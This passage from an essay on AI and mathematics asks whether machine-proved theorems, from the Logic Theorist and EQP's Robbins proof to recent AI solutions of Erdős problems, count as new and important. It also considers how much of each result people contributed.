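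Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that methods of this general kind existed. They had ruled out truth tables, the exhaustive check for propositional logic, because a table is not a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. They also estimated that an automatic search for such a proof of theorem 2.45 would take thousands of years. Wang replied that they had compared their program with a particularly inefficient algorithm. He wrote that "there is no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife" and that they had failed even to kill the chicken. He also saw no reason why his program's printout was less of a proof than theirs.

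Wang's routine method can prove all 52 theorems in a few minutes. Whether this reduces the credit the Logic Theorist deserves for proving 38 of them depends on what the credit is for. Rediscoveries add nothing to mathematics, however hard they were to make, so the 38 proofs had no value as a contribution even before Wang's result.

They are weaker evidence of ability, though. A rediscovery is impressive because it suggests that the finder could have made the original discovery, which matters only if that discovery was difficult. Logicians had known about truth tables for decades, and the table for 2.45 has only four rows. Anyone who took the 38 proofs as a sign that important new theorems were near should have been less confident after reading Wang.

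Pratt partly defends Newell and Simon. In his view, they wanted to know how people solve problems like the ones Whitehead and Russell had set themselves, so they had to use the same axioms and avoid shortcuts that people did not use. Newell, Shaw and Simon did present their program as a way to learn how anyone can solve difficult problems, and the speed of Wang's program is no objection to that project. But the 1958 forecast was about theorems, and Wang's comparison was fair as a test of producing them.

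The same discount should not apply to new results. Hurwitz's two record primes were new even though they came from a routine test that anybody with the same computer could have run. Wang's program does not diminish the 2.85 proof either. The program could confirm in seconds that 2.85 was true, but it used different rules, so it could not find a shorter derivation from *Principia*'s axioms.

Wang's second program has had less attention, although it is more relevant to the forecast. It built formulas out of basic symbols, tested them and kept the theorems that its rules did not class as trivial. In an hour it went through about 14,000 formulas and stored about 1,000 theorems, most of which had probably never appeared in print. So a machine was both proposing and proving new theorems within a year of Simon's speech, and the forecast would have come true almost at once without the word "important".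 Wang found the result disappointing because the rules were too crude to exclude many trivial theorems.

Wang soon improved his programs. *Computation, Logic, Philosophy*, a later collection of his essays, reprints his account of one that worked through nine chapters of *Principia* in nine minutes. The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* reports that these chapters contained 376 theorems, which had taken Wang seven hours to put into code. All of the theorems were already known. Wang expected his approach to lead to "machine proofs of difficult new theorems", but did not say when.

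### How people check novelty now

The Logic Theorist's users could open *Principia* and see that the program's theorems were old. Checking for novelty is much harder when a machine works on problems that people believe are open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe the most careful attempt so far. They gave 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open to Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The system's own checks removed most of the answers, and mathematicians then graded 200 of the rest.

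They found that 137 of the 200 answers were wrong. Of the 63 that were technically correct, only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 answered the problem as worded, and the wording allowed an easy solution. AM's statement that every even number is a sum of primes is similarly correct but useless, since any even number is a sum of 2s.

The researchers then looked for earlier solutions and sorted the 13 into four groups:

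- autonomous solutions, where the system was apparently the first to solve the problem
- partial solutions, where it was apparently the first to answer one part of a problem
- independent rediscoveries, where it worked out a solution and people later found an older one
- problems whose solution was already in the literature, where the system pointed to it

The first two groups together contained five problems and the last two contained eight. So more than half of the useful answers were not new, although every problem had been listed as open. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

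The figure of five is itself a revision. The paper came out on 29 January 2026, and a revision a week later reclassified problem 935 from a new solution to a rediscovery. The machine's proof was no less correct, but it was no longer considered the first. By November, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gave the number of open problems that the system had solved on its own as four.

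Checking a proof by computer can show that it is correct, but not that it is new. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, including problem 397, and another program translated them into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The *Notes* report that problem 397 turned out to be a question from the 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

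People who compile lists of open problems face the same difficulty. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, dropped a group theory problem after a review found the answer in the literature. It also includes solved problems for testing whether AI systems can rediscover the solutions. This is a sensible use of rediscovery because it measures ability and is not presented as a contribution to mathematics. But the test works only if the system had no prior access to the solutions.

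Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a language model reproduces an argument from its training text without giving the source. The model and its users may both fail to detect the copying. The label "independent rediscovery" is therefore partly a guess. If an older solution exists, the finished proof may look the same whether the model worked it out or absorbed it in training.

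The distinction makes no difference to the 1958 forecast once somebody has found the older solution, because the theorem is not new in either case. The greater danger is an older solution that nobody has found. A language model has learned from more papers than any mathematician could read, including obscure ones that a specialist might miss. If specialists search and find no earlier solution, that is good evidence that a person's proof is new, but weaker evidence that a language model's proof is.

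Nobody had to worry that the Logic Theorist had copied its proofs. The 1956 version had about 300 instructions, so anyone could have checked the whole program in an afternoon, and its stored list contained axioms and theorems but no proofs. *Principia* did influence the program indirectly, because Newell, Shaw and Simon chose methods that suited the book's style of proof. But the book did not contain the short proof of theorem 2.85, so the program could not have got it from there.

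## How mathematicians judge importance

Wang's second program stored about a thousand theorems in an hour. Most were probably new, but they were too trivial to fulfill the 1958 forecast. Tao (2026), a Fields Medalist, wrote on the social network Mastodon that anyone can also generate open questions at will, for example by asking for the digit of pi in place 10^(10^10). He thought nearly all such problems deserve no attention because they show no sign of leading to other questions, or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from. He compared good problems to drinking water, which a country surrounded by ocean can still run short of.

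### Five meanings of "important"

Mathematicians may call a problem or a theorem important because:

- it is famous, so that people outside the specialty have heard of it
- it has been open for a long time
- it is hard, meaning that capable people have tried to solve it and failed
- it is useful to other mathematics, because other results depend on it or on the methods in its proof
- it produces understanding, by explaining why something is true or connecting subjects that had seemed separate

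Some problems do well on one of these criteria and badly on the rest. Fermat's Last Theorem did well on most of them, which makes it easy to treat them as one quality.

How long a problem has been open is weak evidence of its difficulty. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) calls most of the Erdős problems that Aletheia solved "quite elementary", although they had been open for decades. A scorer therefore needs a record of failed attempts as well as the date the problem was posed.

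A difficult problem isn't necessarily useful. Nobody knows how to find Tao's digit of pi, and nobody would have much use for it. A problem also isn't necessarily important because a famous mathematician posed it, so we learn very little about a result's importance if we hear only that a machine has solved "an Erdős problem". Erdős posed thousands of questions, but Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* singles out the unit distance problem as both simple to explain and mathematically deep. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

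Even a failed proof can bring understanding. Thomas writes in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that Kempe's false proof of the four colour theorem was still valuable. It established that five colours are enough and introduced what mathematicians now call Kempe chains. A Kempe chain is a connected patch of regions in two colours. Swapping the two colours throughout the patch leaves the colouring valid and may free a colour for a neighbouring region.

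A problem can be fruitful long before anybody has a theorem. People can learn from working on a problem, from knowing that a theorem is true, or from reading its proof, and how much they learn from each may differ greatly. Simon and Newell predicted "an important new mathematical theorem", so it is natural to start by judging the importance of the theorem's statement.

### The Leibniz Prize

The most serious early attempt to write down a standard for machine mathematics came from the Fredkin Foundation, which set up three prizes for automatic theorem proving in the 1980s. The foundation also had a prize for a computer that became world chess champion, and had recently paid $5,000 to Ken Thompson and Joseph Condon of Bell Laboratories for the first chess computer to reach a Master rating. Theorems were much harder to judge because they have no ratings, so the theorem-proving prizes needed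 a written description of what a winning theorem would be like.

A January 1984 announcement, which Amarel (1984) posted as *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery*, gave that job to a committee under Woody Bledsoe, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. Most of the eleven other members were mathematicians, including Paul Halmos and Daniel Gorenstein, but John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, also served. In the mid-1980s the foundation asked the American Mathematical Society (AMS) to appoint a formal committee and run the awards. The AMS's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes* quotes the criteria for the top award, the Leibniz Prize, without naming their author. Bledsoe's committee probably wrote them, but the AMS committee may have revised them.

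The theorem had to be "substantial", and a computer had to have done much of the work of proving it. The criteria first required a paper good enough for one of the better mathematical journals. This is a low standard, since those journals publish many more theorems than anyone would call important, but it would have excluded most of what computers had proved by then.

The paper also had to be a candidate for one of the established AMS prizes, such as the Cole Prize (for algebra and number theory) or the Veblen Prize (for geometry), or even for a Fields Medal. This was a sensible way to avoid defining importance, because prize committees already compare results from different subjects and have no particular interest in whether a computer was involved. The weakness is that the Leibniz Prize judges would have had to guess what another committee would think of the paper.

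Another clause required the proof to be at least as sophisticated as the proofs of certain classical theorems were when they first appeared. One was the fundamental theorem of algebra, which guarantees that an equation such as x⁵ − x + 1 = 0 has a solution among the complex numbers. Another was Brouwer's fixed point theorem. In two dimensions, it implies that if someone crumples a map of a room and drops it on the floor of that room, some point on the map lies directly above the place it represents. The reference to first appearance matters because mathematicians often find shorter proofs later, and a machine's proof should not have to compete with proofs refined over a century.

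Sophistication is a poor test of importance. Cantor's diagonal argument, which shows that no list can contain every real number, fits in a paragraph and is one of the most influential proofs in mathematics. A machine that found something comparable would have had trouble meeting the sophistication clause. The committee may have wanted to exclude theorems that looked impressive but followed from a routine computation. That is a reasonable aim, but it has more to do with the machine's ability than with the theorem.

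Finally, the computer's role "should not be mere auxiliary". This was admittedly hard to define, but the criteria gave examples, any one of which would be enough: new techniques, original and meaningful definitions, interesting intermediate results, or prospects of wider application. So a computer might have qualified without coming up with the theorem, by suggesting a good definition for a proof that people then completed.

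The Leibniz Prize set a higher standard of importance than the 1958 forecast but let the computer do less of the work, so a theorem could have won the prize without fulfilling the forecast.

Apparently nobody ever won the top prize. The AMS lists no recipient, says the prize "was to be awarded", and adds that the prizes have lost their support. Of the two lesser prizes, the Milestone Prize, for foundational work, went to Wang in 1983, J. Alan Robinson in 1984 and Bledsoe in 1991. The Current Prize, for promising ongoing research, went to Lawrence Wos and Steven Winker in 1983 and to Robert Boyer and J Moore in 1991. Both lesser prizes rewarded research in theorem proving, so a researcher could win without producing an important theorem.

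The lack of a winner is some evidence that the judges knew of no machine theorem of Cole Prize quality up to 1991, the last year with an award. It is not evidence about the Robbins proof of 1996, because the prize money may no longer have been available by then.

### Ratings and rankings of open problems

The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to settle the question of importance before a machine solves anything. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a set of unsolved problems, 14 of them in the pilot version, and gave each problem one of four ratings:

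| Rating | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Moderately interesting | Construct graphs that improve a bound on a Ramsey number, which measures how large a network can grow before certain patterns become unavoidable |
| Solid result | Construct certain algebraic surfaces with as many singular points as desired, over number systems in which 1 + 1 + 1 = 0 |
| Major advance | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the symmetries of a particular group, M₂₃ |
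| Breakthrough | Find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that a single pass of the string through itself would undo it |

The ratings came from the mathematicians who contributed the problems. Epoch AI also relied on an editorial board of mathematicians, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026).

The contributors estimated difficulty separately from importance. They guessed how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem, with answers from 2–4 to 50–100, and how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it, with answers from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Many warned that the time estimates might be no better than noise. Separate figures for importance and difficulty are still useful, because a single score would mix up problems that matter with problems that are merely hard.

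Epoch AI described the project as "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of its problems. Simon and Newell could have done the same in 1958 by naming a few open problems whose solution would count as significant.

The ratings have two biases, though. People tend to contribute problems from their own research that they want solved, and may overrate them. Epoch AI also included only problems whose solutions a program can check, which it acknowledges favours concrete questions over building theories.

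Another difficulty is that mathematicians may rate a problem highly in part for the methods they expect a solution to require. Checking whether a polynomial has the symmetries of M₂₃ is quick, but Epoch AI explains that the problem is meaningful because finding such a polynomial seems to require a conceptual approach. If a computer found one after a month of brute-force search, it would establish the theorem the mathematicians had rated, but much of what they had hoped for would be missing. Epoch AI lists this possibility among its caveats.

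*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, instead of asking for opinions. Such a ranking doesn't depend on a panel's taste, and it measures fame among people who write papers. However, it can't easily distinguish between their reasons for mentioning a problem. One paper may contain a theorem that depends on a conjecture, while another mentions the conjecture in its introduction to make its subject sound more exciting. The ranking also favors subjects with many authors over small ones.

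No earlier paper can have mentioned a theorem that a machine states and proves in a single run, so mentions can't be used to judge its importance. Epoch AI's ratings can't cover such a theorem either, because someone must pose a problem before anyone can rate it. Only opinions or citations gathered afterwards could cover it, and Feng and colleagues warn that for most results only a few experts are equipped to judge significance.

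ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) avoids the shortage of experts by having language models compare problems in pairs. The models judge each problem's centrality to its field, reach into other fields, fame and practical impact. ProofAtlas says the resulting ranking is not an expert consensus. A single rank is also little help to someone scoring the forecast, because the hard cases are problems that are famous but not useful, or useful but not famous. A sceptic would also be unlikely to accept language models' judgments as evidence that a machine's achievement is important.

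### How important the three results were

The Logic Theorist's theorems are easy to judge. They were elementary when Whitehead and Russell printed them, and no standard used then or since would rate them as important. The program itself was important, but to a field other than mathematics. Feng and colleagues, who also propose a scale for rating AI-assisted results, similarly call their system's autonomous results milestones for artificial intelligence and do not claim that they are major advances in mathematics.

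The Robbins conjecture is harder to place. It grew out of a list of axioms that Edward Huntington published in 1933. Writing + for "or" and ′ for "not", they are:

- x + y = y + x
- (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
- (x′ + y)′ + (x′ + y′)′ = x

All of Boolean algebra follows from these. Robbins, a student of Huntington's, proposed replacing the last equation with ((x + y)′ + (x′ + y)′)′ = y, which has one "not" fewer. Neither could prove that Boolean algebra would still follow from the shorter equation and the others, or find a counterexample. According to *Robbins equation*, an Encyclopedia of Mathematics article adapted from one by McCune, the problem became a favourite of the logician Alfred Tarski, who gave it to many of his students and colleagues. By 1996 the problem was old and still open, and the list of people who had failed to solve it suggests that it was hard.

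Huntington's axioms were adequate whether or not Robbins was right, so people who used Boolean algebra did not need an answer to the Robbins problem. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical applications, to the size of axiom systems, but no practical ones that the laboratory knew of. According to McCune's article, mathematicians and logicians had also gained little insight into the problem from careful study of EQP's proofs, and every proof known by 2000 was based on EQP's.

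These admissions are believable because they come from the people who had the most to gain from claiming the opposite. McCune published the solution in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning*, a specialist journal for theorem proving, which would not have helped meet the Leibniz Prize's requirement of publication in a leading mathematical journal. The New York Times coverage is poor evidence of mathematical importance, since a computer's success was itself news. On Epoch AI's scale, the conjecture would probably have counted as a solid result at most, with a high estimate for the number of people who had tried to solve it.

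The four colour problem was famous, but its importance for the rest of mathematics is more controversial. Francis Guthrie raised it in 1852 after noticing that four colours were enough for a map he was colouring of the counties of England, and it remained unsolved for about 125 years. Some people have called it an isolated problem. Thomas, who worked with three colleagues on a later proof, quotes Louis Kauffman and Hubert Saleur, who wrote in 1993 that they had found "just the opposite". They considered it central to an area where algebra, topology and statistical mechanics meet.

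Thomas's evidence is that the four colour theorem has many equivalent forms in other subjects. The mathematician T. L. Saaty listed 29. A form due to Kauffman concerns the cross product, which combines two vectors in space into a third at right angles to both. The result of a repeated cross product can depend on the brackets. If **i**, **j** and **k** are the usual unit vectors, (**i** × **i**) × **j** is zero, but **i** × (**i** × **j**) is −**j**. Kauffman deduced from the theorem that, for any two ways of bracketing the same product, each position can be filled with **i**, **j** or **k** so that both ways give the same nonzero answer. For three vectors, **i**, **j**, **i** works, because (**i** × **j**) × **i** and **i** × (**j** × **i**) are both **j**. The general statement is equivalent to the four colour theorem, although it sounds like an exercise.

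These equivalences show that the problem is connected to other subjects. They are weaker evidence of usefulness, because probably few people would have asked Kauffman's question about brackets unless they were thinking about map colouring.

The methods used to prove the four color theorem are a better argument for its importance. Discharging, one of these methods, has become a standard tool in graph theory, and Thomas reports that mathematicians have used ideas from a later proof to obtain more general results. However, Heinrich Heesch suggested discharging before Appel and Haken used it, so much of the benefit came from work on the problem and would have existed without the computer's part in 1976. Thomas nevertheless calls Appel and Haken's work a major breakthrough, though he adds that the theorem is still not fully understood.

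Under a lenient reading of "important", any problem that good specialists had tried and failed to solve could qualify. Both the Robbins conjecture and the four colour theorem do. A strict reading would require something like the Leibniz Prize's comparison with major awards. The Robbins conjecture almost certainly fails that standard. There is a good case that the four colour theorem meets it, and anyone who disagrees has to give usefulness much more weight than fame or difficulty.

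### Solving problems and understanding them

Both readings assume that solving an important problem is itself important. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) accept that AI systems can now solve major problems, but object to using solved problems as the measure of AI's progress in mathematics. They regard solving as "only a tool and proxy", and conceptual understanding as the goal.

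The medallists argue that the proxy used to work because a person who solved a famous problem had nearly always found new ideas on the way. Other mathematicians then studied these ideas, simplified them and eventually put them into textbooks. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce and rush to announce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, leaving nobody with a reason to do the slower work of studying and simplifying the ideas. The objection has a long history. Collas (2026) quotes the geometer William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding".

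Mathematicians can gain understanding from a problem without solving it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He looked at the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, whose differences are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences of those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are 6 and 6. He found that taking differences of nth powers n times always gives a constant row, in which every number is n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This did not prove the theorem, but he understood polynomials better when he came to study them.

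Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, told that story in support of the letter but declined to sign it. He sees mathematicians as lying on a spectrum, from those who value understanding mainly as a means to solving problems to those who value solving problems mainly as a means to understanding. He did not want to tell a large part of the profession, including himself, that their attitude was wrong. If he is right, a panel's verdict on a theorem such as Robbins's could depend on which sort of mathematician was on it.

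In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and that no individual can absorb all of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but notes that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades. Doğan's point also applies to the Leibniz Prize, which relied on journals and prize committees to recognise quality.

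The medallists criticise proving theorems as a goal, but the 1958 forecast can be correct even if the goal is a bad one. Simon and Newell predicted a theorem, which is what the medallists call the proxy. A machine could prove one without teaching anyone much, just as a chess program can become world champion without improving anyone's understanding of chess.

The word "important" makes this reply incomplete. In 1958 a reader would have expected an important theorem to bring new ideas, because such theorems generally had. But mathematicians also call statements important before anyone has proved them. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's Claude models in November 2026, as djbinder recounts. Long before that, mathematicians had proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and any correct proof of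 the hypothesis, even one that nobody could follow, would remove the "if" from all of them.

So the medallists' objection has more force against the Robbins conjecture, which had few applications, than against a theorem that other results depend on. The most mathematicians could have hoped to gain from a proof was insight into why three short equations are enough to define a Boolean algebra, and EQP's proof gave them very little.

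## How much humans supplied, tested on the Robbins proof

EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture was the first anyone had found, and mathematicians accepted it as correct. It is less clear how much of the achievement was EQP's own. Herbert Robbins posed the problem, Steven Winker reduced it to one that looked easier, and William McCune wrote the program, chose its settings and ran it repeatedly until it succeeded.

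People can supply a machine with:

- the problem
- intermediate goals, which are easier statements from which the result would follow
- the design of the program
- the search parameters
- decisions about which runs to stop and which to continue
- a reading of the output, including the recognition that it settles the question

*Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) quotes McCune as calling the solution automatic in the sense that the user did not know it beforehand. As a test of whether human help matters, this rules out the worst case, in which a person gives the machine the answer and the machine returns it. But the test is too lenient, because a solution could pass even if the user already knew half of it.

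A better rule is that help reduces the machine's credit to the extent that it supplies mathematical information about the particular problem that the machine would otherwise have had to find. A faster computer supplies no such information. Similarly, a doctoral supervisor who suggests a topic gets little credit for the thesis, while one who supplies the main lemma gets a lot.

It also helps to apply a removal test, which considers whether the machine would still have reached the result without a particular human contribution, with everything else unchanged. If it would have, there is little reason to reduce its credit for that contribution. If it would not have, the contribution was necessary, but necessary help doesn't always reduce credit. EQP needed electricity, for example, and that doesn't reduce its credit.

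### Winker's two conditions

In the form that McCune (1996) uses in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, which swaps x and y in Robbins's equation, the two equations are:

- Huntington's equation: (x′ + y)′ + (x′ + y′)′ = x
- Robbins's equation: ((x + y)′ + (x + y′)′)′ = x

Huntington's and Robbins's equations are easy to confuse, and Colton's survey prints Huntington's as Robbins's. A Robbins algebra is any system that obeys Robbins's equation and in which the order and bracketing of a sum make no difference. Every Boolean algebra is a Robbins algebra. The problem was whether every Robbins algebra is Boolean, that is, whether Huntington's equation follows from Robbins's.

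A computer can often refute a false conjecture in algebra by building small systems until one of them breaks the rule. That could not work here, because every finite Robbins algebra is Boolean. One way to see this is:

1. Take any element x and form x, x + x, x + x + x and so on. A finite algebra has only so many elements, so the list must repeat.
2. Suppose that two x's add up to the same element as five x's. Then three x's add up to the same element as six. If c is the sum of three x's, it follows that c + c = c. A similar c exists wherever the repetition starts.
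3. Winker proved that a Robbins algebra containing such a c is Boolean. This is the first of three results in McCune's *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* (1996).

So a counterexample would have to be infinite, and no program could find one by filling in tables.

Winker heard about the problem in 1979 from his adviser, J. Berman. Lawrence Wos of Argonne suggested that he look for extra conditions that would force a Robbins algebra to be Boolean. Argonne's provers easily showed that some conditions were enough, such as x′′ = x for every x. Winker then found two much weaker ones:

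- First condition: there are elements C and D with C + D = C.
- Second condition: there are elements C and D with (C + D)′ = C′.

Both are trivial in a Boolean algebra, where D can be 0. The first implies the second, because if C + D and C are the same element, so are their negations. The reverse wasn't obvious, because no one knew whether two different elements of a Robbins algebra could have the same negation.

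Winker proved by hand, with insight from prover searches, that either condition makes a Robbins algebra Boolean. To solve the problem, it was then enough to show that every Robbins algebra contains one suitable pair C and D. He did this in the early 1980s and published it in *Robbins algebra* (1990). According to McCune, nobody made significant mathematical progress between then and October 1996.

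### How EQP searched

EQP works only with equations, and its basic step is to replace an expression with an equal one. For example, take a second copy of Robbins's equation with new letters, ((u + v)′ + (u + v′)′)′ = u. Put (x + y)′ for u and (x + y′)′ for v. The part (u + v)′ has now become the whole left-hand side of the original equation, so EQP can replace it with x. This gives a new equation:

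(x + ((x + y)′ + (x + y′)′′)′)′ = (x + y)′

This equation is true in every Robbins algebra, but it doesn't look like progress, because it has 20 symbols, not counting brackets, while Robbins's equation has 13. Further steps produce many equations that are even longer. Unlike the programs in the four colour proof, EQP had no finite list of cases to get through, so its search could have gone on forever.

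Order and brackets further increase the number of expressions a prover has to handle. There are 120 ways to write a sum of four different terms, and a simple prover would treat them as 120 different expressions. EQP stores one standard form and ignores order and brackets when it checks whether two expressions can match. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives the example of f(x) + c + h(x) and h(c) + c + f(y). These match if x and y are both c, but a program can find the match only if it is allowed to reorder the terms.

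The disadvantage is that two sums can match in an enormous number of ways. Hurd's example is x + x + x and y + z + u + v, which have 1,044,569 matches. One of them substitutes u + v for each of x, y and z, so that both sides become three copies of u + v. EQP used a heuristic that keeps only the simplest matches, which reduces the number to 139.

EQP's heuristic could block every route to a proof, so the program was doing heuristic search, as the Logic Theorist had done forty years earlier. A failed run was therefore no evidence that the conjecture was false. EQP also used a restriction called "basic", which stopped it from working inside expressions introduced by an earlier substitution. EQP could have rewritten those expressions before the substitution, so the restriction avoided duplicated work.

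McCune set a size limit of 70 for the successful run, so EQP discarded any equation with more than roughly 70 symbols. Setting such a limit is risky because a low one may exclude an equation that every proof needs, while a high one may let in more useless equations than the program can handle.

EQP searched for a proof by contradiction. McCune gave it Robbins's equation and the assumption that no C and D satisfy Winker's second condition, and it derived equations until one contradicted the assumption. The input kept this assumption on a separate list, which EQP checked new equations against but did not use to derive more. Winker's condition therefore determined when EQP stopped but did not guide its search.

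### The runs of 1996

The New York Times made the process sound simple. According to the extract in Burkhead's *breakthrough in AI* (1996), McCune gave EQP the conjecture on 2 October and the computer produced a proof on 10 October.

That describes only the last run. McCune's article in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reports fourteen searches of several days each, totaling about five weeks of computer time. He tried different combinations of the heuristic, the "basic" restriction, the size limit and the rule for choosing which equations to work on next. The successful run took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory. The others must have averaged between two and two and a half days, depending on whether the fourteen include the successful one.

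In the passage Marciszewski quotes, McCune warned that the Robbins proof had not been a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". The user ran the program, read the output, adjusted the search parameters and ran it again to get a "well-behaved search". McCune added that several of the searches succeeded.

The proof had only fifteen lines, according to Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics*. The program was running in the background, and nobody noticed it had finished until a day later.

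### Taking the human contributions away

EQP does not propose statements, so it would have had nothing to prove without Robbins's question. This is a reason to deny that EQP discovered the theorem, but it shouldn't count against crediting EQP with the proof, because Andrew Wiles relied just as much on Fermat's question for his.

The program's design is harder to judge. Since 1980, people had tried other provers on the problem, including Otter, and all of those provers had failed. That is fairly good evidence that something in EQP's design was necessary, although computers also became faster over those sixteen years. But if every design choice counted against the machine, no machine could ever get credit. The design should count against EQP only if McCune built it around this one problem.

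McCune apparently did not design EQP specifically for the Robbins problem. *33 Basic Test Problems* (1997), which he wrote while the problem was still open, tests EQP on 33 theorems, mostly about structures that resemble lattices and groups. It also includes proofs of Winker's two results, so he was certainly thinking about Robbins algebras, but EQP's built-in treatment of order and brackets is useful for any operation that behaves like addition.

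A size limit of 70 is more specific. If McCune had known the proof, he could have set the limit just above the length of its longest equation, which would have given EQP information about the answer. But he did not know the proof, and he chose his settings based on the results of earlier runs. Several searches succeeded, so the result did not depend on a single lucky combination of settings.

A small program could probably have done much of McCune's tuning by trying one combination of settings after another. Five weeks of computer time was practical even in 1996. His judgment of which searches were well behaved and which deserved more time would have been harder to automate. The tuning should reduce EQP's credit only a little, because it contained little information about Robbins algebras.

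A stricter standard would require people to fix the settings for a whole class of problems in advance. In *An Entry in the 1992 Overbeek Theorem-Proving Contest*, Lusk and McCune (1992) list one group of settings for a basic set of problems and another for an equality set. They also report failures on equality theorems 6 to 10. The Robbins runs would not have met this standard, because McCune kept changing the settings while working on a single problem.

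Somebody also has to read the output, and in one earlier case an open question would have gone unanswered if nobody had. In 1966, as Beeson recounts, a user was guiding an interactive prover called SAM towards a proof of a known theorem, and noticed that one of the equations SAM had derived led directly to the answer to a related open question.

McCune had specified what EQP should search for, and the program could detect the contradiction itself, so no person had to recognize the proof. Checking it took more human work. EQP could not yet write out a proof in enough detail for a proof checker, so McCune used EQP's proof to guide another program, Otter, to a second proof, which a very simple program then verified. This made EQP's proof more trustworthy but did not help EQP find it.

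### Whether EQP needed Winker

Winker's contribution is the hardest to dismiss because it was mathematics about this problem. He supplied the conditions and proved that they were sufficient.

EQP did not depend on Winker's proofs. Programs had found their own proofs for his first condition in 1992 and for his second in 1996, before the October run. Argonne National Laboratory's *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* gives times for later versions of these proofs. The first took 1,902 seconds, about half an hour. The second took 608,688 seconds, about seven days, which is almost as long as a program needed to solve the Robbins problem itself.

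By October 1996, machines had found proofs for the steps that lead from Robbins's equation to Boolean algebra, but they had not found the idea of going through those steps. Winker had realised that a condition as weak as (C + D)′ = C′ was worth aiming at. His results were also already known to be true when programs reproved them, and it is easier to let a computer run for a week when a proof is certain to exist.

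Later searches did not use Winker's second condition. The web page for McCune's 1997 journal paper, *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, presents a single search in which EQP derived both the first condition and Huntington's equation. In *Robbins Algebra*, Veroff (2002) later posted a single Otter derivation of Huntington's equation. He believed that earlier presentations had given the result only as a sequence of lemmas, and he seems to have overlooked EQP's direct proof.

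This looks like a successful removal test, because the later searches used the same program and equations and reached Huntington's equation without Winker's proofs. The October run also depended less on Winker than it first appears, since his condition did not steer the search. If McCune had set EQP to search only for Huntington's equation, it could have derived the same equations for the first eight days, and would then have continued.

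However, McCune might not have let the run continue. He had stopped the other runs, or they had reached some limit, after two or three days on average. By the later searches he knew that the conjecture was true, that EQP could prove it and which settings worked. He knew none of this on 2 October. An experimenter who knows that a proof exists will wait longer and try more settings than one who suspects that the search is futile.

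The later searches show that EQP could solve the problem without an intermediate goal, but not that it would have done so in October 1996. For a fair test, someone would have had to run EQP with only Huntington's equation as the target, before anyone knew the answer, and with as much patience as McCune gave the successful run.

The difference matters for the 1958 forecast, which was about a new theorem. The October run produced the first proof, but it relied on Winker's condition to show that the problem was solved. The direct derivation didn't need the condition, but by then the theorem was no longer new. Popular accounts tend to merge the two. Beeson and Hurd both describe the solution as a derivation of Huntington's equation, which leaves out the role of Winker's condition in the October proof.

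On a lenient reading, the October proof was the machine's own work, since EQP did the part that nobody else had managed. A strict reading would require a run with no intermediate goals from people and no adjustments for the particular problem, which excludes the October run because it had both.

### An interaction card for EQP

Feng and colleagues propose recording this sort of history in a standard format they call a Human-AI Interaction Card. The card lists in order what people asked or contributed and what the system produced, and ends with a link to the original prompts and outputs. They suggest publishing at least the most important prompts and outputs whenever a machine's contribution was essential.

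A card for the Robbins proof might look like this:

| Contributor | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| Human | Robbins asks whether his equation can replace Huntington's (1930s) |
| Human | Winker proves by hand, with insight from prover searches, that a pair with (C + D)′ = C′ would be enough (early 1980s) |
| EQP | Finds its own proof of Winker's result (1996) |
| Human | McCune asks EQP to derive Winker's condition from Robbins's equation |
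| EQP | Finds no proof in a series of runs lasting several days each |
| Human | McCune reads the output and adjusts the search parameters between runs |
| EQP | Derives Winker's condition in an eight-day run |
| Human | McCune uses the proof to guide Otter to a second one, which a simple program checks |
| Original input and output | McCune posted the input file, the proof and EQP itself on the web |

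The card's main advantage over a newspaper story is that it makes Winker hard to forget. But it doesn't show how much each row matters, since posing the question and proving that a weak condition is sufficient each get one row.

Failed runs are also easy to omit. One of Feng and colleagues' cards records three questions about a family of constants in arithmetic geometry, each followed by a fully correct solution from Aletheia. The project grew out of a wider test on research problems, and on most of those problems no system made progress without help. The card begins after people had chosen which success to follow up, so it leaves out those failures.

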